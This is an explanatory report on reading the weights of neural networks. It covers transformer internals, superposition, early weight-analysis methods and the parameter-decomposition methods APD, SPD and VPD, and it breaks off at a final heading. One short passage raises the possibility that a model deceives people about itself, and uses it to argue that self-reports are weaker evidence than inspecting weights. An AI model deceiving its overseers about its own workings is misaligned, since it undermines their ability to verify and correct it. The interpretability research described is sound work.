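# Reading the weights of neural networks: current limits, and whether other architectures would make it easier

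## What weights are and what it would mean to read them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. Networks have anywhere from millions to trillions of weights (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*), and nobody chooses any of them by hand. Developers design the training process but do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they do not, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that a person who opens such a system sees "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

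Weight inspection is the attempt to work out what a network does, and why, from those stored numbers. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a wider field that looks for the mechanisms inside trained networks using any available method.

### The parts of a transformer

Most work on weights concerns language models, and most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An embedding matrix first gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all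 earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several parallel heads, each with a query, key, value and output matrix (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). Let x be the stream at the current position and x_i the stream at position i, which is either the current position or an earlier one. The head computes a query W_Q x and a key W_K x_i for every such position, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. Softmax turns these products into fractions that sum to one. The head then computes a value W_V x_i at each position, averages the values in proportion to the fractions, multiplies the average by W_O and adds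 the result to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the matrices have two separate functions, with W_Q and W_K determining which positions the head takes information from, and W_V and W_O determining what information it takes and what it adds.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Its first matrix computes weighted sums of the stream, one for each neuron. A nonlinearity then acts on each sum separately. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer multiplies the results by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. Without the nonlinearity, the two matrices could be multiplied into one. With ReLU, a neuron's outgoing weights affect the output only on inputs where its sum is above zero.

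A single entry in one of these matrices means very little by itself. Layers communicate only by multiplying the stream by matrices and adding to it, so an engineer could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, and change the weights without changing how the model behaves.

### Weights, activations and self-description

Activations are the numbers that a network computes while it processes a particular input. They include the residual stream, the outputs of neurons, and the fractions that attention heads compute, although engineers often call those fractions "attention weights". If a model processes a question about France and then a line of verse, every activation may differ between the two runs, but the weights stay the same.

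Most interpretability research has studied activations. Goodfire, which develops its own weight-based method, compares activations to the model's thoughts in its *Paper Summary* and says that reading a thought does not explain the computation that produced it. Sharkey and colleagues likewise argue that activations are the inputs and outputs of a mechanism, while the mechanism itself consists of parameters and nonlinearities.

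Asking a model how it works differs from reading its weights because the answer is another output, which may not match the computation that produced it. Amodei writes that asking a model whether it deceives people is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist, in that the reply can be informative but nobody should rely on it.

Weights are harder to study than activations, but an account of them could cover more inputs. A study of activations can draw only on inputs that somebody has run, and its findings can depend on which inputs were chosen. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which a tool trained on activations from general text found no good counterpart for the concept of refusing a harmful request, while the same kind of tool trained on chat conversations did find one. The weights determine what the model will do on every possible input, so an account of them could in principle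 extend to inputs nobody has tried. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, distinguish explanations of why a model behaved as it did on one example from a global account that supports reasoning about the model more broadly. They think the most ambitious version of interpretability needs the global kind.

The other reason to read weights is to edit the model. Engineers can alter activations while a model runs. Anthropic once turned up the activations for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But this doesn't change the stored model, so the effect lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. A permanent change has to be made in the weights. Braun and colleagues argue that activation-based accounts are a poor guide to making one, because they describe the network with simpler functions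 of a different form from its own, which makes it hard to tell which weights correspond to which part of the description. They say this mismatch also makes it hard to predict what the network will do on data unlike the data in the study.

Having the weights does not provide either benefit. Elhage and colleagues compare reading them to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program, whose machine code completely specifies what it does.

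### Superposition

The obvious way to begin is to study one neuron at a time. This sometimes worked in image models, where researchers found neurons that responded to cars and saw from the connections that a car neuron responded to wheels below and other car parts around them. Amodei reports that some neurons in language models were just as clear, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

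The leading explanation is superposition. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and they usually assume that each feature has a direction in the space of activations. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than n features if their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. There is considerable pressure towards this, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

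Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Each feature has an arrow of length one, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap between any two is their dot product, the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. The stored vector for an input is the sum of the arrows of the features present. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and applying ReLU.

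| Features present | Stored vector | Read back | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, because its overlap with the others is negative and ReLU removes it. Two features together are recovered at half strength, and three together cancel out. Whether the overlap is worth it depends on how often features occur together. If each appears independently on one input in a hundred, about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. That share rises to 57% if each appears on half of all inputs.

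The example also shows why units can be polysemantic. The first coordinate of the stored vector rises with one feature and falls with each of the other two, so no single label fits it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When the features were present all the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. For three equal features, the best arrangement is the triangle above, which gives each feature two thirds of a dimension. Networks without the final ReLU never learned such arrangements.

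Superposition also affects the weights. In the triangle, the effective connection from the first feature's input to the second feature's output is −0.5, though the task requires no connection there. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They are a by-product of superposition but can still influence the model's output, so anyone tracing connections between features has to distinguish them from useful ones. The researchers describe this in an informal note and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

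It is uncertain how far the toy results apply to real networks. Elhage and colleagues said in 2022 that it was very unclear what to generalize, and in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether superposition correctly describes large models or is only a useful working assumption.

### Pieces, removals and measurements

If neurons are the wrong units, a common alternative for weights is the rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors. Each entry is a number from the first vector times a number from the second. The matrix responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output, scaled by how much of the input direction is present. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and parameter decomposition is the search for a sum whose terms have separate roles.

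The standard way to test whether a part of a network has a given function is ablation, which means removing or shrinking the part and checking whether the output changes. In Goodfire's example, a model's weights may encode both that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue, and removing the first fact should make no difference on a prompt about the sky. Ablation can mislead when the effects of different parts cancel out. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, which suggests that neither matters, but removing either one alone changes the score by 5. Braun and colleagues therefore require that the output stay the same when supposedly unneeded parts are removed in any combination, fully or partially.

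Two measures show how much a model's output has changed. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a language model predicts real text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. KL divergence measures how much the altered model's predictions differ from the original model's. To calculate it, take each possible next token, multiply its original probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its original probability to its altered one, and add up the results. The divergence is zero only when the predictions are identical. If the original model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the altered model splits it evenly, the divergence is 0.37. An alteration can change many individual predictions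 without changing the average loss, and KL divergence detects those changes.

The main tool for reading activations is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the rest. Each position in the list, called a unit, may correspond to one feature. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model has a billion or more concepts. Rebuilding the vector loses information. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced real activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million units, and GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

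A transcoder looks similar but imitates a computation. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained wide, sparsely active layers to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The language model stays frozen while the transcoder trains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 units per layer and ablates a unit by setting its activation to zero. A transcoder's weights are easier to trace than those of the original layer, but what they show applies to the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates that layer accurately.

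Researchers also have to judge whether a unit or component makes sense to a person. They can do this with the intruder test, which doesn't require a written explanation. In the version described in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model sees four texts that activate the unit and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Many units score no better than the 20% expected from guessing. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the test to units from a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, and only 61 of 141 beat chance by a statistically significant margin. A high score means that the inputs that activate a unit have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't measure how the unit affects the output.

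### Finished models and readable ones

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are post hoc tools, used to analyse a model that was trained for performance alone. The alternative is to build a model whose own parts are readable, for example by training it with few connections. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call this intrinsic interpretability in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Their test is that the readable parts must lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output directly. A sparse autoencoder fails this test because deleting it doesn't change how the model runs. Some designs fall in between, with readable parts on the main path and a side channel that carries whatever those parts leave out.

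Readable models used to perform poorly. Gao and colleagues think recent designs show that this trade-off is not inevitable. A year earlier, Sharkey and colleagues were less optimistic. They wrote that many attempts to make activations readable through training had reduced performance too much, and that superposition had returned anyway.

Whichever route researchers take, they need a way to tell a correct reading from a merely plausible one. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach practical goals such as controlling it. A reading of the weights should therefore let people predict, verify and edit.

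Predicting means stating what the network will do on an input before running it, and the prediction counts only if the input is unlike those the researchers worked from. Verifying means checking the account against the network itself. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposal, then revise the parts or the roles if it fails. An account that no ablation could contradict has not been tested. Editing means changing chosen weights to alter one behaviour without affecting the others. A successful edit is limited evidence that researchers understand the weights, because further training also changes behaviour without anyone knowing which weights did what. The edit supports a reading when researchers used that reading to specify the weights and the effect in advance.

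## Reading the raw matrices, and why it stops working

The first attempts to read weights directly used the trained matrices themselves, or simple products of them. The four methods described here date from 2020 to 2022. Each revealed recognisable structure, and researchers still use several of them as parts of newer methods, but none extends to a whole language model with a standard architecture.

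### Plotting the connections between neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) claimed that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) explained how to do this for InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The weights between two layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. Choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a small two-dimensional grid, which a researcher can plot to see where the input neuron raises the output neuron's activity and where it lowers it. To find out what each neuron stands for, the researcher generates an image that activates it strongly and uses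 that image as a label. Since every neuron has many inputs, the researcher usually looks only at those with the largest weights.

One neuron examined this way responds to patches with a colourless centre. Its strongest inputs are neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights of adjacent layers and saw that these inputs jointly detect the absence of colour in the middle of the patch.

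The method depends on neurons whose function a person can name, and language models mostly lack such neurons. It also leaves out a long tail of small weights. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in that tail, but they suspect it could be a lot because polysemantic neurons exist.

### Multiplying attention matrices together

Attention layers allow a different approach, because their matrices act in pairs. The score between the current position x and an earlier position x_i is the dot product of W_Q x and W_K x_i, which equals xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_i. W_Q and W_K therefore affect the score only through their product, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. Likewise, W_O and W_V affect what the head adds to the stream only through their product, W_OV = W_O W_V.

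If we ignore position, the stream that enters the head in a one-layer model contains only token embeddings. Multiplying the head's matrices by the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U then gives two tables whose rows and columns are tokens. The first, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives a score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The second, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how much each earlier token, if the head takes information from it, raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

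Elhage and colleagues did this for transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, making a token that had appeared earlier more likely to appear again. The tables also explained some odd errors. One table stores where a head takes information from and another stores what the head does with it, so the head can't represent every combination of three tokens separately. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

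In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues found what they call induction heads, which work this way. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. A head in the second layer uses that information to find earlier occurrences of the current token, and raises the score of the token that followed. If this account is right, the heads should work on any repeated sequence, even a meaningless one. They did work on repeated strings of random tokens, which is a good test because those strings looked nothing like the training text.

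But even one-layer models produced far more than anyone could read. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a large database. They fully understood the algorithm, but nobody can hold the tables' contents in mind. The tables also leave out MLP layers, which have about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The measurements can also be wrong. The researchers later reported that a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads in the two-layer model.

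Researchers still use these products. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) includes them in a full expansion of a one-layer transformer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses versions of them to connect the pieces of a learned decomposition.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

Researchers can also read an MLP layer as a kind of memory, in which each neuron's incoming weights are its key and its outgoing weights are its value. The layer's output is the sum of these values, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

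In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and found the 25 training passages that most activated each one. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every key's passages. In lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, and in higher layers they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes. Finding these passages required running the model over its training set, so the keys were not read from the weights alone.

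The values can be read without any input. Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the key's most activating passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the layers above, agreement rose to 3.5%, far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still didn't match. One explanation they offer is that lower layers use different coordinates from the unembedding matrix.

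In a second study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked the easier question of whether the top 30 tokens have something in common. For example, one value vector in the 12-layer GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators looked for any pattern that covered at least four of the tokens, and also annotated random vectors with similar statistics for comparison.

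| Model | Top tokens that fit a concept, real values | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 16-layer Wikipedia model | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| 12-layer GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

The gap shows that the projection picks up something real, and the right-hand column shows how readily people find patterns in noise. But a layer's combined output is not readable just because its individual values are. When Geva and colleagues projected the whole output of a GPT-2 layer, only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a concept other than common function words and punctuation. In the 2020 study, the layer's top token did not match the top token of any individual value in at least 68% of cases.

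Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to keys and attention matrices, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They ignored biases and the normalisation step that rescales the stream between layers. They used the transpose of the embedding matrix to approximate its inverse, because with the exact inverse, the few top tokens that a person has time to read represented the vector badly. They also compared two models of the same design trained from different random starting weights. The layers of one matched the corresponding layers of the other once both were in vocabulary coordinates. They then used these coordinates to move a film-review classifier from one model into another without further training. In 30% of cases, the result reached 70% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%.

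*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes MLP layers as memories, and its title states its conclusion.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) derives units from the weight matrix itself, rather than taking each neuron as a unit as vocabulary projection does. It writes a matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each term has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed in 2022 that these directions might be interpretable.

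One advantage of SVD is that its result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream rotates the singular directions with it and leaves the singular values unchanged.

SVD works poorly on features in superposition because it returns perpendicular directions, and those features are not at right angles to each other. Suppose the three arrows from the earlier example are the rows of a matrix, which then reads three features from a two-dimensional vector. SVD can return at most two terms for these three features. The two strengths are also equal (both 1.22), so any pair of perpendicular input directions is an equally valid answer, and the decomposition does not reveal the directions of the arrows.

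Cao and colleagues describe the early SVD studies as limited in interpretability. This is a judgement of past work rather than a measurement, since they compare only learned decompositions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues liken their own learned method to SVD with two changes. It allows more terms than SVD and chooses them by their effects on the rest of the network, including the nonlinearities.

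### One function, many sets of numbers

Suppose two matrices act one after the other with nothing in between. For any invertible matrix R,

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁),

because R⁻¹ and R cancel. The pair on the right contains different numbers but computes the same function.

The simplest case has two inputs, with W₁ and W₂ both equal to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Reading these weights seems easy, since each middle unit copies one input and passes it to one output. Now let R be a rotation by 45 degrees:

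R = [0.71, −0.71; 0.71, 0.71] and R⁻¹ = [0.71, 0.71; −0.71, 0.71],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The new first matrix is R and the new second matrix is R⁻¹. Every middle unit now mixes both inputs and every output mixes both middle units, yet the network still returns exactly what it receives. If a ReLU acts on the middle units, however, the two versions are no longer equivalent.

| Input | Middle units, original | Middle units, rotated | Output of both, no ReLU | Output with ReLU, original | Output with ReLU, rotated |
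|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which direction each neuron represents. An engineer can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the network's output, but can't mix neurons together. The neurons of an MLP layer are therefore reasonable candidates for units of analysis, although superposition often makes them bad units.

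No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream, or between W_Q and W_K, or between W_V and W_O, so the individual entries there mean nothing. The products W_QK and W_OV avoid part of this problem because any change of coordinates inside the head cancels out. Multiplying them by the embedding and unembedding matrices also cancels any rotation of the residual stream.

### Interference between features

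Even with good coordinates and good units, superposition leaves interference weights. Olah and colleagues had studied these in a toy model, and Turner, Wu and Batson later found them in a tiny trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters.

They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 units, then multiplied matrices together to get an explicit number for every connection between tokens, positions, units and output scores. There were about 331 million of these numbers, which are called virtual weights.

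When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it predicts the final "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output scores is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who sorted the connections by size would therefore start with one that does nothing useful.

Turner and colleagues therefore measured two other quantities. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The "utions" weight was harmful, and roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness, sensible continuations in capital letters came top, with "T" first and "E" second.

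The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide. For a unit that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and they were helpful. But nobody can tell from size alone when it is a good guide.

Filtering out the ineffective weights still leaves millions to explain, even in a one-layer model. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Tens of millions remain even if the researchers count only those whose benefit is statistically clear. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. This estimate also ignores the effect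 of removing many weights at once.

### Nonlinearities and paths

Multiplying matrices works only when there is nothing nonlinear between them. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and a third adds the two. The third neuron's value is the absolute value of x, so it is 3 when x is 3 or −3. If a researcher ignores the ReLUs and multiplies the weights, the connection from x to the third neuron is 1 − 1 = 0, and x appears to have no influence.

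Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in InceptionV1. Some of its neurons detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture in a given place excites such a neuron in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights.

For a fixed set of active ReLU neurons, a layer is a linear function, and one matrix describes it exactly. But the set changes with the input, and ten neurons allow up to 1,024 sets. Attention has a similar problem, because softmax makes the attention fractions depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues record the fractions from one run and hold them fixed, which makes the output of an attention-only model a linear function of the tokens. This description is exact only for that text. Other researchers have tried to redesign the layers so that fewer nonlinearities interfere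 with reading the weights.

Depth adds another difficulty, even in a model without MLP layers. At each layer, information can pass through one of the heads or skip the layer, so a model with L layers of h heads has (h + 1)^L routes from input to output. With 12 heads per layer, that is 13 routes for one layer, 169 for two and about 23 trillion for twelve. This count leaves out how earlier heads affect where later heads take information from. Most routes may contribute very little. Elhage and colleagues found that removing the effect of all routes through two heads made little difference in their two-layer model, but they suspected that such routes matter more in larger models.

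### Which inputs occur

Weights determine a network's behaviour on every possible input, including enormous numbers of inputs that never occur, and nothing in the weights marks which inputs do occur. Nobody could have known from the matrices that "utions" never follows "IN". Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

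Cao and colleagues make the same point about decomposing a matrix. There are many ways to do it, and the weights alone do not show which of the resulting components the model uses. They therefore learn the components together with features of the model's activations. Turner and colleagues needed about 537 million tokens of text to estimate effectiveness. In practice, then, researchers need data as well as the weights.

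That somewhat weakens the case for studying weights instead of activations. If researchers discard a connection because it had no effect on their sample, they may lose one that matters on unusual inputs, which a study of activations would also miss.

### What automation could remove

Some of these obstacles would remain no matter how much work people or machines did. The residual stream has no true coordinates to find, though this does little harm because researchers can use only quantities that stay the same under a change of coordinates. Researchers also need data, because the weights don't contain information about which inputs occur. And a single matrix can't describe a layer whose active neurons change from input to input, so a correct account has to include the conditions under which each part acts.

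Labelling, by contrast, is limited by labour. Annotators in the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues took 8.5 minutes per value vector. The 12-layer GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, has 36,864 of them, so labelling them all would take over 5,200 hours. Language models can now do similar work. Cao and colleagues had one run the intruder test on 200 components for each method they compared, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. But a language model needs the same control as a human annotator, because it too may find concepts in random vectors.

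Counting routes also takes work, but the number of routes grows so fast with depth that faster checking would not be enough. An automated method would have to discard nearly all of them without examining each one.

More computing power would also partly help with interference, since measuring the helpfulness of every virtual weight took too much computation even for a model with 2.9 million parameters. But Turner and colleagues suspect that even a better way of ranking the weights would not leave a much smaller set, because too many of them are helpful. They think the remaining difficulty comes from the units they chose, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if they described it in different ones. It is not clear from the weights which units those would be. As Bushnaq and colleagues put it, a network's parameters form a single vector with no obvious division into parts.

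## Splitting trained weights into components

Neurons, attention heads and singular directions are poor units for reading a language model's weights. Braun and colleagues argue that better units exist, and that researchers can find them by checking which parts of the weights a network uses on which inputs. If they are right, researchers can make an ordinary network readable without redesigning or retraining it.

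Parameter decomposition starts from the observation that much of a network does nothing on any given input. A part of a matrix that reads one direction contributes nothing when the activations are at right angles to that direction, and a ReLU neuron contributes nothing when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. Weights that repeatedly matter on the same inputs may belong to the same mechanism, so the method looks for a way to split the weights so that each input needs only a few of the pieces. This assumes that the network is modular, with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Braun and colleagues make this assumption and say that nobody could split a network into separate working parts if it were false.

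They split the weights instead of imitating the layers with a transcoder because the pieces add up to the original weights and act through the original nonlinearities, so any subset of them forms a network with the same architecture. A transcoder can compute things the layer could not, so it may match the layer's output through a different computation. Parameter decomposition also works the same way on any weight matrix, whereas methods that decompose activations have had trouble with attention layers.

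### From APD to VPD

The method has gone through three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) appeared in January 2025 and introduced the idea of components that sum to the network's weights. Each component contained as many numbers as the whole network had weights, so a thousand components took up a thousand times as much memory as the network. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, which can be a bad guide to the effect of removing a whole component. For example, if an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a tiny change makes almost no difference, but a large one may make the head attend somewhere else.

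Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, addressed both problems. It splits each matrix separately into rank-one components, which take only two vectors each to store. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a learned function that predicts which components an input needs, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, and other researchers applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small. SPD had two problems on whole language models. Random removals seldom include the most damaging combinations, and Braun and colleagues found that a deliberate search could identify combinations that reproduced the model's output worse than chance. SPD also did too little to stop a single component from doing two unrelated jobs.

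Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from May 2026, addresses each of these problems. During training, a second optimiser searches for the most damaging component removals, and a new penalty discourages components from being active too often. These changes allowed the researchers to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model.

### Components and a remainder

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

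W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each term U_cV_cᵀ is a rank-one component that reads the direction V_c and writes the direction U_c. The remainder Δ is whatever the components leave out, so the components and Δ sum exactly to W. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

The three arrows at 120 degrees show why the extra components help with superposition. Suppose a matrix has the three arrows as its rows, and its output passes through ReLU. SVD can split this matrix into at most two pieces, but VPD can use three components, one for each row. When the first feature appears alone, the rows produce 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns both negative numbers into zero. Removing some or all of the second row's component raises its −0.5 to at most 0, so the output after ReLU is still 0. Each feature on its own therefore needs only one component, so VPD's criteria favour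 the split into rows, which also reveals the arrows.

### Which components an input needs

A separate network, the causal-importance function, assigns every component a number g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 1 means that removing the component there would change the model's output, while 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. In this report, a component is active at a position if g is above zero there.

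The function is a transformer that takes the inputs to all the model's decomposed matrices at once, and it is trained together with the components. The dimensions Braun and colleagues list for the experiment described below imply that it has about 540 million parameters, nearly 20 times the number of weights it helps to explain. It is also an ordinary dense network, so its importance values need to be checked independently.

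VPD checks them by running the model with altered weights. It multiplies each component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask has to be 1. If g is 0.4, the mask can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. Masks can differ from one token to the next. For every permitted setting of the masks, the altered model's predictions should stay close to the original's, as measured by KL divergence.

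Braun and colleagues use a counterexample to explain why it isn't enough to preserve the output when all the inactive components are removed together, although that rule would be much easier to meet. Someone could invent a separate component for each training example that reproduces the model's output on that example. Each component would have an importance of 1 on its own example and 0 on all others. One more component, with an importance of 0 on every example, would make the total equal the original weights. Every example would then need exactly one component, and the reconstruction would be perfect. But this decomposition can be built without looking inside the model. It is a lookup table of the training data and would be useless on a new example.

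A network with a single weight shows how the stricter rule excludes the lookup table. Suppose the weight is 3, so the network multiplies its input by 3, and there are two training examples. The lookup table has one component of 3 for each example and a third component of −3, so that they sum to 3. On the first example, removing both inactive components leaves a weight of 3, which is correct. But the rule also permits keeping the second example's component in full, which makes the weight 6 and doubles the output, or keeping half of it, which makes the weight 4.5. The lookup table therefore fails, while a single component of 3 that is active on both examples passes.

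The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one prompt and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. If they didn't, each explanation would hold only for its own prompt, and researchers couldn't explain the whole model by studying more prompts.

### The five losses

VPD trains the components and the importance function to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

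L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ.

Nobody can test every setting of the masks, so the first two terms test only a sample of them. The stochastic loss draws each r at random and measures the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions. The adversarial loss measures the same divergence after another optimiser has adjusted the values of r to maximise it.

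An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose a hundred inactive circuits each shift an output slightly, half by +0.01 and half by −0.01, so that their effects cancel. An adversary that removes the fifty negative ones leaves a shift of 0.5, even though the model was not really using any of the circuits. For evaluation, Braun and colleagues therefore make the adversary apply the same values of r to every text in a batch, so it has to find a general fault in the decomposition and can't exploit the noise in one text. During training they use a version that needs less compute. It keeps its values of r from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step.

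The importance loss adds up |g|^p over all components and positions, which pushes the importance function to mark as few components as active as possible. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss when p is 2, but about 0.40 when p is 0.4, so reducing small values to zero lowers the loss much more towards the end of training.

The frequency loss discourages a single component from doing two unrelated jobs. If two unrelated components write to the same direction, their sum is also a rank-one matrix, and the importance loss does not favor keeping them separate. The frequency loss multiplies each |g|^p by log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of that component's |g|^p over the whole batch. Suppose one component has an importance of 1 at 256 positions and the other at a different 256. The importance loss totals 512 whether they are merged or separate.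 The frequency loss is lower when they are separate, totaling 2 × 256 × log₂ 257, or about 4,099, compared with 512 × log₂ 513, or about 4,609, when they are merged.

The last term is the average squared size of the entries of Δ. The remainder can have any rank, so a large remainder could hide complicated computations.

### What the decomposition of a small model recovered

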